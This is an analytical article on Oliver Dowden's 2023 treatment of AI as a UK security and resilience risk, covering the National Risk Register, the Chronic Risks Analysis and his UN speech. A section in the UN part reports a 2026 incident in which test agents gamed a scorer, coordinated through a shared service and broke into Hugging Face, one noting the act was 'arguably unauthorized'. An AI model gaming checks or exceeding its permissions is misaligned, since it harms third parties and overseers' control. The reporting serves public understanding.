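# Oliver Dowden on AI as a security and resilience risk, 2023

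## Why did AI risk fall to a Cabinet Office minister in 2023?

Oliver Dowden, a British Conservative politician, was the senior minister in the Cabinet Office from October 2022 to July 2024. The department supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the UK government. During 2023 Dowden spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to national security, first to MPs and the press and then, in September, in a speech to the UN General Assembly (2023). The UK already had a technology department with its own ministers and AI policy, but he was responsible for preparing the country for emergencies and for its cyber security, and AI became part of both jobs that spring and summer.

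According to the UK Government's biography, *The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP*, Dowden became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title that now usually goes to the senior Cabinet Office minister, on 25 October 2022. He also became Secretary of State in the Cabinet Office on 9 February 2023 and Deputy Prime Minister on 21 April 2023, and he held all three posts until 5 July 2024. He already had some experience of technology policy from serving as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport from February 2020 to September 2021. In a New Statesman profile, *Who is the real Oliver Dowden?*, Hayward (2023) describes him as a long-standing ally of the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, whose leadership campaign he had managed. Dowden also chaired eight meetings of the government's emergencies committee during the evacuation from Sudan in spring 2023.

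The formal duties matter more here than the titles. The UK Government's page *Deputy Prime Minister* lists oversight of resilience, national security and cyber security, and economic security. In government usage, resilience is the ability to prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from emergencies and longer-term harms. This brief is so wide that it can include almost any new danger.

In the House of Commons debate *National Resilience* (2023) on 11 May, the Conservative MP Tobias Ellwood asked for a dedicated AI minister, arguing that hostile actors were bound to exploit AI and that regulation lagged behind the technology. Dowden replied that the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for exploiting AI's opportunities, while he was responsible for the "major resilience challenges". He saw his task as making sure the UK was ready for whatever threats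 emerged.

In practice the division was much less clear, because DSIT also did much of the work on AI's dangers. In a written statement to Parliament that September, the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the department reported that it had set up a central function to identify, measure and monitor AI risks. It also housed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million team whose role included evaluating the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. By then DSIT also had a minister with AI in his title, Viscount Camrose. The Independent reported that when the Prime Minister's spokesman was asked whether AI might threaten humanity's existence, he said Michelle Donelan's science ministry, DSIT, was leading on that issue.

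Dowden had a duty to prepare for harm, whatever its cause, and was responsible for cyber security, the field in which he raised AI most often. He did not control AI regulation or the testing of models.

Dowden's brief also covered economic security, including the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers examine and block company takeovers on security grounds. In the same Commons session, another Conservative, Andrew Selous, asked how the government would protect British capability in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Dowden answered that Sunak had asked him to chair a new committee on economic security, which had met the week before.

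### The machinery behind the job

Most of the arrangements Dowden used to prepare for emergencies were new. In December 2022 he launched the UK Government's Resilience Framework, a plan running to 2030. Its principles are that everyone who has to prepare for risks should share an understanding of them, that preventing emergencies is better than dealing with them afterwards where possible, and that businesses, charities and the public should help the state prepare. Ministers would set standards for the private sector but enforce them by regulation only in the highest-priority cases.

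Dowden's foreword to the framework cites the war in Ukraine, Covid-19, climate change, cyber attacks and "rapid technological change", but does not name AI. An earlier Cabinet Office minister, Penny Mordaunt, had already connected AI with resilience. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recalled that in July 2021 she had envisaged a full resilience strategy that would help the government understand humanity's prospects against AI and other dangers. The think tank called the framework a welcome first step.

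Two units in the Cabinet Office did the daily work. The department had handled long-term preparation and crisis response together until September 2022, a month before Dowden arrived, when it split them between a Resilience Directorate for preparation and a COBR Unit for emergencies (named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis). In its 2023 update to *The UK Government Resilience Framework*, the Cabinet Office argued that the split had given both tasks more stability and capacity. That year the COBR Unit dealt with floods, water outages and the failure of an air traffic planning system. Because the Resilience Directorate did not have to drop its work for such emergencies, it had at least some chance of attending to slower problems. The Cabinet Office gave AI as an example, describing it as a continuing challenge that could make sudden emergencies worse.

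Neither unit owned the risks themselves. Under the lead government department model, each risk belongs to one department, which must assess it and plan for it. The Home Office is responsible for fire, for instance, and the environment department for water. Risks are assigned this way because departments hold the money and legal powers. The model copes badly with dangers that cross departmental boundaries, according to the framework. Officials had known that pandemic flu was a risk, but they classed it as a health emergency, so there was limited planning outside the healthcare sector. AI fits the model poorly for the same reason. A system that helps someone write malicious software, forge a video or look up how to make a weapon creates work for several departments, and each could reasonably assume that another was responsible.

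When the government launched the framework, in *Government to strengthen national resilience*, it announced a new sub-committee on resilience under the National Security Council, where senior ministers settle security policy. Dowden chaired the sub-committee. In December 2023 Pat McFadden, his Labour opposite number, asked whether the centre of government was strong enough to make departments prepare. Dowden replied, in the Commons session *Risk and Resilience* (2023), that the sub-committee's task was to hold them to account.

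People who have worked in the system disagree about how much such a committee can do. Ed de Minckwitz, Dowden's former chief of staff, defended the approach before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026. Neither members nor witnesses had yet had the chance to correct the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). De Minckwitz thought the lead department model could work as long as departments did not "mark their own homework". He told the peers that resilience tends to lose out to whatever crisis is under way, and that a standing committee creates a secretariat and a programme of work, brings issues to the most senior decision-makers and obliges the Treasury to attend.

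Paddy McGuinness, a deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, was more sceptical. He argued that it was hard enough to make the National Security Council's own structure work, and that further bodies attached to it become redundant. In his own job, he could call meetings that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury about a department's money, and get the Prime Minister to reprimand a minister. He thought the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster already was the minister for resilience, and that everything depended on the holder's authority and the priority he gave the subject. Dowden was well placed to exercise authority as the Prime Minister's deputy and friend. But that authority depended on the Prime Minister, and on AI Dowden would have been using it on a department that had its own mandate from the same Prime Minister.

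### How AI entered Dowden's statements

On 19 April 2023, two days before his promotion to Deputy Prime Minister, Dowden addressed CyberUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, in Belfast. In *CyberUK* (2023), the trade body techUK introduced him as the government's lead minister for cyber security. Dowden's *CyberUK speech* is a good baseline because the published text does not mention AI, although ChatGPT had been publicly available for almost five months.

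The speech was mainly about Russia. Dowden announced an official alert to the operators of critical national infrastructure. Hacking groups sympathetic to the invasion of Ukraine had begun to look for ways into these systems, and he compared them with the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary force. The hackers wanted to disrupt or destroy, whereas earlier attackers had wanted to spy or make money. Foreign governments often did not control them, so they were less likely to show restraint. But he said the government did not think these groups could yet cause widespread damage in the UK.

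He also set out plans to deal with cyber attacks in general. Every infrastructure sector would get resilience targets to meet by 2025, and he was considering whether to bring all private firms working in those sectors under cyber regulations. A new scheme, GovAssure, would assess the cyber security of each government department every year. De Minckwitz, who still argues for the scheme's use of measurable standards, told the Lords committee in 2026 that the government had since admitted it had not brought the public sector up to the required level.

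Dowden discussed AI in an interview with The Times in the second week of August 2023, days after his department had published the 2023 National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious risks facing the UK. The fullest account outside that newspaper is STV News's *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'*. Dowden called AI "a total revolution" that would transform almost every part of life within years and in some cases months. He thought it was faster and more extensive than the Industrial Revolution or the arrival of the internal combustion engine. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, had already compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in May, when he told a Commons committee that its effect on jobs could be as big, as Fox News noted in its report of the interview.

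Much of what Dowden told The Times was optimistic. The Home Office was already using AI in processing asylum claims, and he thought it could cut the paperwork in the red boxes that ministers take home. He said AI was good at drawing together large amounts of information from different places and bringing people to the point where they could decide, but he added, "Ministers are never going to outsource to AI the making of decisions." He did not discuss how far a minister who reads only an AI summary is still making the decision. He recalled that the motor car had put blacksmiths and farriers out of work, and he saw it as the government's job to help people move into new occupations. He hoped AI would take over the boring parts of jobs and leave people the interesting ones.

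On security, Dowden told the newspaper that "you can shortcut hacking by AI" and that people could use it to help them do other destructive things. He said that terrorists might use it to learn more about dangerous material, and that "disaffected people" already existed and AI would enhance and multiply what they could do.

Dowden had raised a similar worry in his Belfast speech in April, but the hackers he described then had the motive to wreck infrastructure and lacked the ability. If AI supplies some of that ability, more people become a threat even though nobody's intentions have changed. This argument doesn't assume that AI systems act on their own, but it does depend on evidence that AI helps an attacker substantially more than a search engine or a criminal forum would. Neither STV News nor Fox News reports that Dowden offered any. He thought the data leak that the Electoral Commission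 had announced that Tuesday was "precisely" the kind of threat ministers had been warning about, but neither report connects the leak with AI. His concrete example of AI misleading people was a fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. He asked how many viewers had spotted the fake at first glance, and how many kept the impression even after they learned the truth.

Dowden seems to have been aware of the gap. He told The Times that ministers should avoid overstating these dangers and proceed "on an evidential basis", but that the risk was real and somebody had to address it.

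A few days later, on 14 August, the government published its *National Cyber Strategy 2022 Annual Progress Report 2022-2023* (2023). In the foreword, Dowden put AI on a level with the war in Ukraine, writing that Russia's invasion and rapid advances in AI had "altered our world", with significant consequences for national security, prosperity and the UK's power in cyberspace. The foreword to the Resilience Framework, eight months earlier, had mentioned the war but not AI. Dowden also wrote that officials across the national security community were drawing on outside expertise to understand how states, criminals and others might use AI to attack the UK, and were looking at how AI might strengthen its defences.

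The foreword put more emphasis on AI than the threat assessment that followed it. In the body of the report, officials still judged cyber crime, particularly ransomware, to be the most significant threat to citizens, small businesses and most infrastructure operators. They mentioned AI in the same sentence as internet-connected devices, as a technology whose development had sped up sharply.

On 7 September Dowden spoke to techUK about the government's cyber security priorities for the year ahead. Most of the speech covered familiar threats, according to Computer Weekly's *Deputy PM urges UK plc not to lose focus on cyber* (2023). The UK had been the third most attacked country in the world the year before, after the United States and Ukraine, and a breach of the file transfer tool MOVEit had exposed the personal data of about 60 million people. But he also announced the theme of the next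 CyberUK conference, "Future tech, future threat, future ready", where delegates would discuss how attackers might use generative AI and quantum computing.

The National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the conference, quoted Dowden in *Get future ready, set, go* (2023) as saying that technologies "like AGI and quantum computing" could help with climate change and food security if people adopted them safely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across all mental work, and no such system existed in 2023. The term may have been a slip, since the rest of the agency's announcement refers simply to AI.

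## How did the 2023 National Risk Register treat AI, and was that enough?

On 3 August 2023, days before Dowden's interview with The Times, the Cabinet Office published a new edition of the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. In his foreword, Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and brought "a number of risks". But the register has no emergency scenario for AI and gives it no score for likelihood or impact. The editions published in 2025 and 2026 still treated AI as a background problem.

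### How the register scores a risk

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* covers 89 acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. For each risk, the responsible department works out a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The scenario is meant to help with planning rather than to predict what will happen.

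The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. It can use records and models to estimate the chance of a flood. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and turn the result into a percentage.

Impact takes in seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, disrupted services, economic loss and damage to the UK's international relations. Officials score each kind from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one number. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the figures. Both final scores run from 1 to 5, and each step is a large one:

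| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario within the period | Impact: example range for deaths | Impact: example range for economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Cyber attacks on infrastructure, for example, score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The likelihood score means the government put the chance of its worst-case scenario at 5% to 25% over two years. An impact score of 3 corresponds to 41 to 200 deaths or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. But the score combines all seven kinds of harm, so an attack that cut off services for long enough could presumably score 3 with few deaths.

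The score is also an average. The register has separate pages on cyber attacks against gas, electricity, civil nuclear sites, fuel supply, health care, transport and telecommunications. But the government grouped its most sensitive risks when it plotted them, so attacks on infrastructure appear as a single point. A hospital manager can't tell from that point whether an attack on the health service is more or less likely than one on the power grid.

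This calculation could easily take account of AI. In the register's terms, Dowden argued to The Times that AI raises attackers' capability while their intent stays the same, so the likelihood of an attack should go up. But officials had finalised the underlying classified assessment in autumn 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. They updated the wording on AI for the 2023 edition, with references to that year's policies. The scores for cyber attacks still came from the older assessment, and can hardly have reflected what attackers might do with the new chatbots.

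### AI among the chronic risks

Apart from the foreword, the register discusses AI only in two short passages of its second chapter, in a part on chronic risks, which are continuing challenges that gradually erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. In the first passage, officials described AI as a risk that the government was examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", such as an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, or a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. The passage does not mention the hacking and terrorism that Dowden talked about the following week.

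The second passage is mostly about policy. It covers the government's AI taskforce, the safety summit it had promised to host, its 2021 AI strategy and its plan for a central team to monitor AI risks. The neighbouring passages on other chronic risks include estimates of the damage. Antimicrobial resistance, for instance, causes an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, and serious and organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year. The register gives no estimate for AI, only "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how transformative the technology would be.

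The register's treatment of AI was closer to an acknowledgement that the government still had to make a full assessment than to a full assessment, though some journalists read it as one.

The government kept chronic risks out of the register to make it as usable as possible for people who deal with emergencies, including local responders and the operators of power and water networks. These readers need to know what equipment and staff to have ready. A chronic risk such as antimicrobial resistance calls for a different response, which governments carry out over years by cutting unnecessary use of antibiotics and paying for new ones. The 2020 register had included chronic risks, but officials took them out of the classified assessment in 2022 and the public version followed. The change came out of what officials described as the most substantial review of the assessment since it began. The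 Royal Academy of Engineering challenged the method from outside, and a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning also informed the review.

The UK Government also plans for consequences that many risks share. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff need the same backup arrangements whether or not the attacker used AI. For this kind of misuse, a separate AI entry would add little, as long as the departments responsible for cyber, chemical and biological attacks revise their scores as AI improves.

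The arrangement works much less well for a danger that no existing entry covers. The clearest case is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Without a scenario for it, no department has to write down how such an event might unfold, who would respond and what powers they would need. Ministers also have no score to compare with those for a flood or a pandemic when they divide up money and attention.

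Loss of control would have been hard to quantify in 2022, but the register included other risks without precedent. Officials assessed a terrorist attack on a ship, although nothing like their scenarios had happened in or near UK waters, and they scored a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. They could show their uncertainty with lines around the plotted point. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but heatwaves, floods and droughts each have an entry. The government could have treated AI the same way, leaving the general trend among the chronic risks and writing one or two scenarios for emergencies AI might cause.

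Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, criticised the register's handling of AI in 2023 and proposed a sub-committee of the National Security Council for AI. Dowden already chaired one on resilience, but it covered every kind of emergency. A committee on AI alone would have let several departments settle who was responsible for what. It would not by itself have supplied the missing scenario, and its effectiveness, like that of Dowden's committee, would have depended on whether its chairman could make departments act.

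### The promised analysis

Dowden returned to the subject on 4 December 2023, when he gave Parliament the first annual statement on resilience. *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement* lists "malign AI use-cases" among the threats to the country's safety, along with the aftermath of the pandemic, Russian aggression, extreme weather and cyber attacks. He said nothing else about AI in the statement, and the phrase covers only deliberate misuse by people.

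His new announcements were about other things, including a training academy for resilience, a website with advice for households, and £10 million for research on risks to the economy and public finances. In the exchanges that followed, Labour's Pat McFadden mentioned AI, and Dowden replied about cyber security.

In the statement, Dowden said the government was developing new analysis of chronic risks and "a programme of action", and would publish both the next year. The register had left chronic risks to a separate process, so the government's full account of AI as a national risk depended on this work.

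The analysis did not appear in 2024. Dowden left office that July after the general election, and McFadden became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. McFadden (2025) therefore announced the analysis to Parliament on 8 July 2025, in *UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, together with a general plan for resilience.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks and gives none a probability. Officials argued that such risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual scoring to work well, so they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. The mitigations they list are examples and may not represent current government policy, so the document is not the programme of action Dowden had promised.

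AI has a four-page entry, which is far more specific than anything in the 2023 register and concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Officials warned that biased training data could lead to unfair decisions and that attackers could insert harmful data to distort a model's outputs. They expected criminals to use AI to commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. Automation might put people out of work and reduce income tax revenue. Easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers, and a diagram links frontier AI to the design of bioweapons. In the longer term, countries competing for economic and military advantage might find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

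The entry does not mention loss of control. Its closest remark is that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Parts of the entry were also old for a document published in mid-2025. Officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 government review. Eight of the entry's fourteen references date from 2023 or earlier, and the six newer ones are all UK government publications. McFadden called the analysis a snapshot and planned a new one before the end of the Parliament.

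The analysis at least gave departments a common description of how people might misuse AI, but it gave emergency planners no estimate of how likely or severe each kind of misuse would be.

### Loss of control goes to another register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed out that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. He said the loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the science department, DSIT.

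By 2026 part of the government had accepted that loss of control of AI was a risk worth writing scenarios for. Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* on 5 March 2026 that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI, with transformative effects on society and national security.

Keeping the scenarios in DSIT makes some sense, because the department also houses the people who test advanced models. But the government writes the National Risk Register for councils, emergency services and infrastructure companies, and it rates different kinds of danger on the same scale. Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios in DSIT's register, and he didn't explain how they would be shared with the people who would have to deal with the consequences. In 2023 Dowden had told MPs that DSIT was responsible for AI's opportunities and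 that he was responsible for the major resilience challenges, but by now those roles had been almost reversed for loss of control.

### The 2026 register

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026. Darren Jones, who had criticised the 2023 register, presented the new one and was now the minister answerable for it. The Cabinet list of 6 July in Hansard (2026) gives his posts as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, Dowden's old office.

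Jones spoke about AI much as Dowden had. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, he told Parliament that criminals could use AI to attack computer systems in new ways, but that it also brought huge opportunities. The government's annual resilience statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), also described AI as a threat "if it is weaponised by criminals".

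The 2026 register has 95 risks, six more than the 2023 edition. Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and interference in the democratic process. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a slightly different list, which omits cyber attacks on police systems but includes disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. AI is on neither list. It still has no entry of its own because officials assess chronic risks separately, and the guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of one.

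One of the additions, "Digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and involved no attacker. The scenario scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. So the government was willing to write a scenario for a technology that goes wrong without anyone intending harm, once there had been a large example.

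Officials have also tried to link AI more closely to the risks that have scores. Departments responsible for acute risks must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect those risks whenever the register is updated. This partly addresses the 2023 edition's main weakness on misuse. The UK Government accepts that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry.

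Yet cyber attacks on infrastructure have the same scores as in 2023, 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Officials may still have taken AI into account. The likelihood band runs from 5% to 25%, so the estimated chance could have risen from 6% to 24% without changing the score, and better defences may have offset some of the attackers' gains. But readers of the public register can't tell whether AI has made such an attack four times as likely or made no difference.

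In 2025 the government also merged the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit, ending the split between long-term preparation and crisis response that was new when Dowden arrived. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) presents the merger as a way to deliver practical improvements. Departments now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, which should avoid the long delay between assessment and publication that left the 2023 scores out of date on AI.

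The Cabinet Office is also reviewing how it assesses risks and is considering using several scenarios for a single risk, with changes to follow from 2027. Multiple scenarios would make it easier to add an AI scenario to an existing risk, although the office's description of the review does not mention AI.

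## What dangers did Dowden describe to the United Nations, and how strong was his case?

On 22 September 2023 Dowden spoke in the UN General Assembly's general debate in New York, where each member state sets out its priorities. Wingate (2023), in *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN*, reports that Sunak stayed away, blaming diary pressures, and that critics accused him of snubbing the event. Dowden led the delegation in his place and met several technology companies during the trip.

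The recording of Dowden's speech on the United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2023) page runs for just over 19 minutes. He began with the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya and the war in Ukraine, then gave most of the speech to AI, which he called "the biggest transformation the world has known". He was also promoting the AI Safety Summit that the UK was about to host at Bletchley Park in November. The published text lists dangers but does not explain how any of them would unfold, although LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) described him as laying out a dystopian future.

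### From hacking to loss of control

Dowden started with harms he said the world had already seen: teenagers hacking into bank details, terrorists targeting government systems, criminals deceiving voters with deepfakes and bots, and states suppressing their own people. He cited no actual cases. Each harm involves someone using AI with bad intentions, which was also his main worry in The Times that August.

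He then turned to "agentic frontier AI", meaning frontier models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Its main risks, he said, would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He didn't define the three words. Misuse would include a criminal getting a model to write malicious software. Misadventure is an accident, as when a hospital relies on a system that fails for kinds of patients who weren't in its training data. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a harmless example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

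Dowden said the summit would look at the most serious possibilities. He named damage to biosecurity, more people becoming able to carry out cyber attacks, and "losing control of the machines themselves". The first two are mostly forms of misuse, while the third would most likely come from misalignment. His list went well beyond the National Risk Register published seven weeks earlier.

### Cyber attacks and the break-in of July 2026

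Dowden gave no evidence for his 2023 warnings about AI-assisted hacking, but there is good evidence now. In a 2026 joint statement, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, said that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber security, and work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The statement describes what the models can do but gives no count of attacks, and its purpose was to make firms improve their defences. Still, it supports Dowden's view that AI makes attackers more capable.

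In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. This incident fits Dowden's other categories better.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, or flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to find out what they could do. But the sandboxes all used one internal service for installing software, and agents discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

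Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

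The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. They concluded that the automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for details of the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. On 10 July they found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next day they were running commands on the company's servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but added that it served the goal. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the record of their actions.

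OpenAI's security mistakes in the Hugging Face breach amount to misadventure, and the agents' pursuit of a passing score by means nobody had approved is misalignment. Dowden listed these as separate sources of risk, but here each made the other worse. The breach was not misuse. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

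Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the term. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff then stopped the test and locked away the model mainly responsible. People could still stop these systems, though OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

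In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, argued that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. This was a projection, and he used it to argue for a policy. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

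### The argument from expert opinion

Dowden's argument in 2023 was roughly that the people who build frontier AI cannot explain or predict what it does, but they are still trying to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every way. Some of them expect it within a few years. He added that hundreds of experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and concluded that governments that ignore the danger endanger their citizens.

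Dowden put his first premise too strongly. Developers know how they train a model and can measure how well it performs on many tasks, but they have much more trouble predicting how it will behave in a new situation. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. Investigators could explain a good deal afterwards because the agents had written out their reasoning. This evidence supports Dowden's claim about prediction more than his claim about explanation.

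The second premise was true of some leading companies, but an aim isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transformative AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He expected AI to become "better than humans at essentially everything". More than two years after Dowden's speech, superintelligence was still a forecast, though a leading developer took it seriously.

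Dowden relied most on the third premise. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dowden quoted the sentence in reply to anyone who thought the warnings were science fiction, and called it an "expert consensus".

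A list of signatures can't establish a consensus, because people who disagree don't appear on it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued that talk of future catastrophe distracted people from harm AI was already doing. The sentence also doesn't say how likely extinction is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

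Surveys are better evidence because they also reach people who would never sign. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In a smaller survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though so small a sample is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

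"Consensus" was an overstatement, though Dowden could fairly have said that many experts took the risk seriously. He had told The Times that ministers should avoid overstating the dangers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei, who had signed the statement, later complained that warnings in 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but he also thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026.

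Dowden made a better argument in the speech but gave it only one sentence. He said AI would be a tool for both good and ill, and that governments must "prepare for both and insure against the latter". People insure their houses without expecting a fire. If the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of it justifies some spending, without waiting for experts to agree. The UK government already plans this way, since its risk register includes very unlikely disasters.

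The insurance argument doesn't settle how much governments should spend, however. They can't prepare for every unlikely catastrophe, so somebody still has to estimate the risk and whether the spending would reduce it. Dowden mostly wanted governments to test models and meet more often, which would cost little compared with the possible loss. Even people who dismissed the risk of extinction could support this, because the same tests might catch a model that helps hackers.

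Others wanted much more precaution. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who they wrote should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", according to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

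### Could anyone hold back the tide?

Dowden rejected a pause in AI development because he believed companies and countries were already in a global race. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide," he told the Assembly, and he saw "no future" in which AI did not develop at an extraordinary pace.

The race between two labs has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that slows down while its rival carries on loses ground and makes the world little safer. If the rival slows down, the lab can take the lead by carrying on. So each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that they both slowed down. This is a good reason to doubt that any lab will slow down for long by itself. But two labs could slow down together if each could check on the other and cheating carried a penalty. Dowden's conclusion holds only if this is impossible too, and he gave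 no argument that it is.

In 2026 many people inside the industry accepted his account of the race but drew a different conclusion. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They agreed that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

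In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree limits with government help, and that their governments try to reach terms with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the prisoner's dilemma, because they would let each company see whether the others were complying. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

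Dowden may still have been right to oppose a pause in 2023. Amodei thought the idea had "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Dowden had given a different reason, which was that a pause was impossible. Even in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He disagreed with Dowden only about whether the pace of development could change.

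Dowden's claim would be true if no agreement could both include China and let the parties verify compliance, or if training a leading model became so cheap that governments could not track everyone doing it. It would be false if the main developers held back for a sustained period, under rules that outsiders could check, and no rival overtook them.

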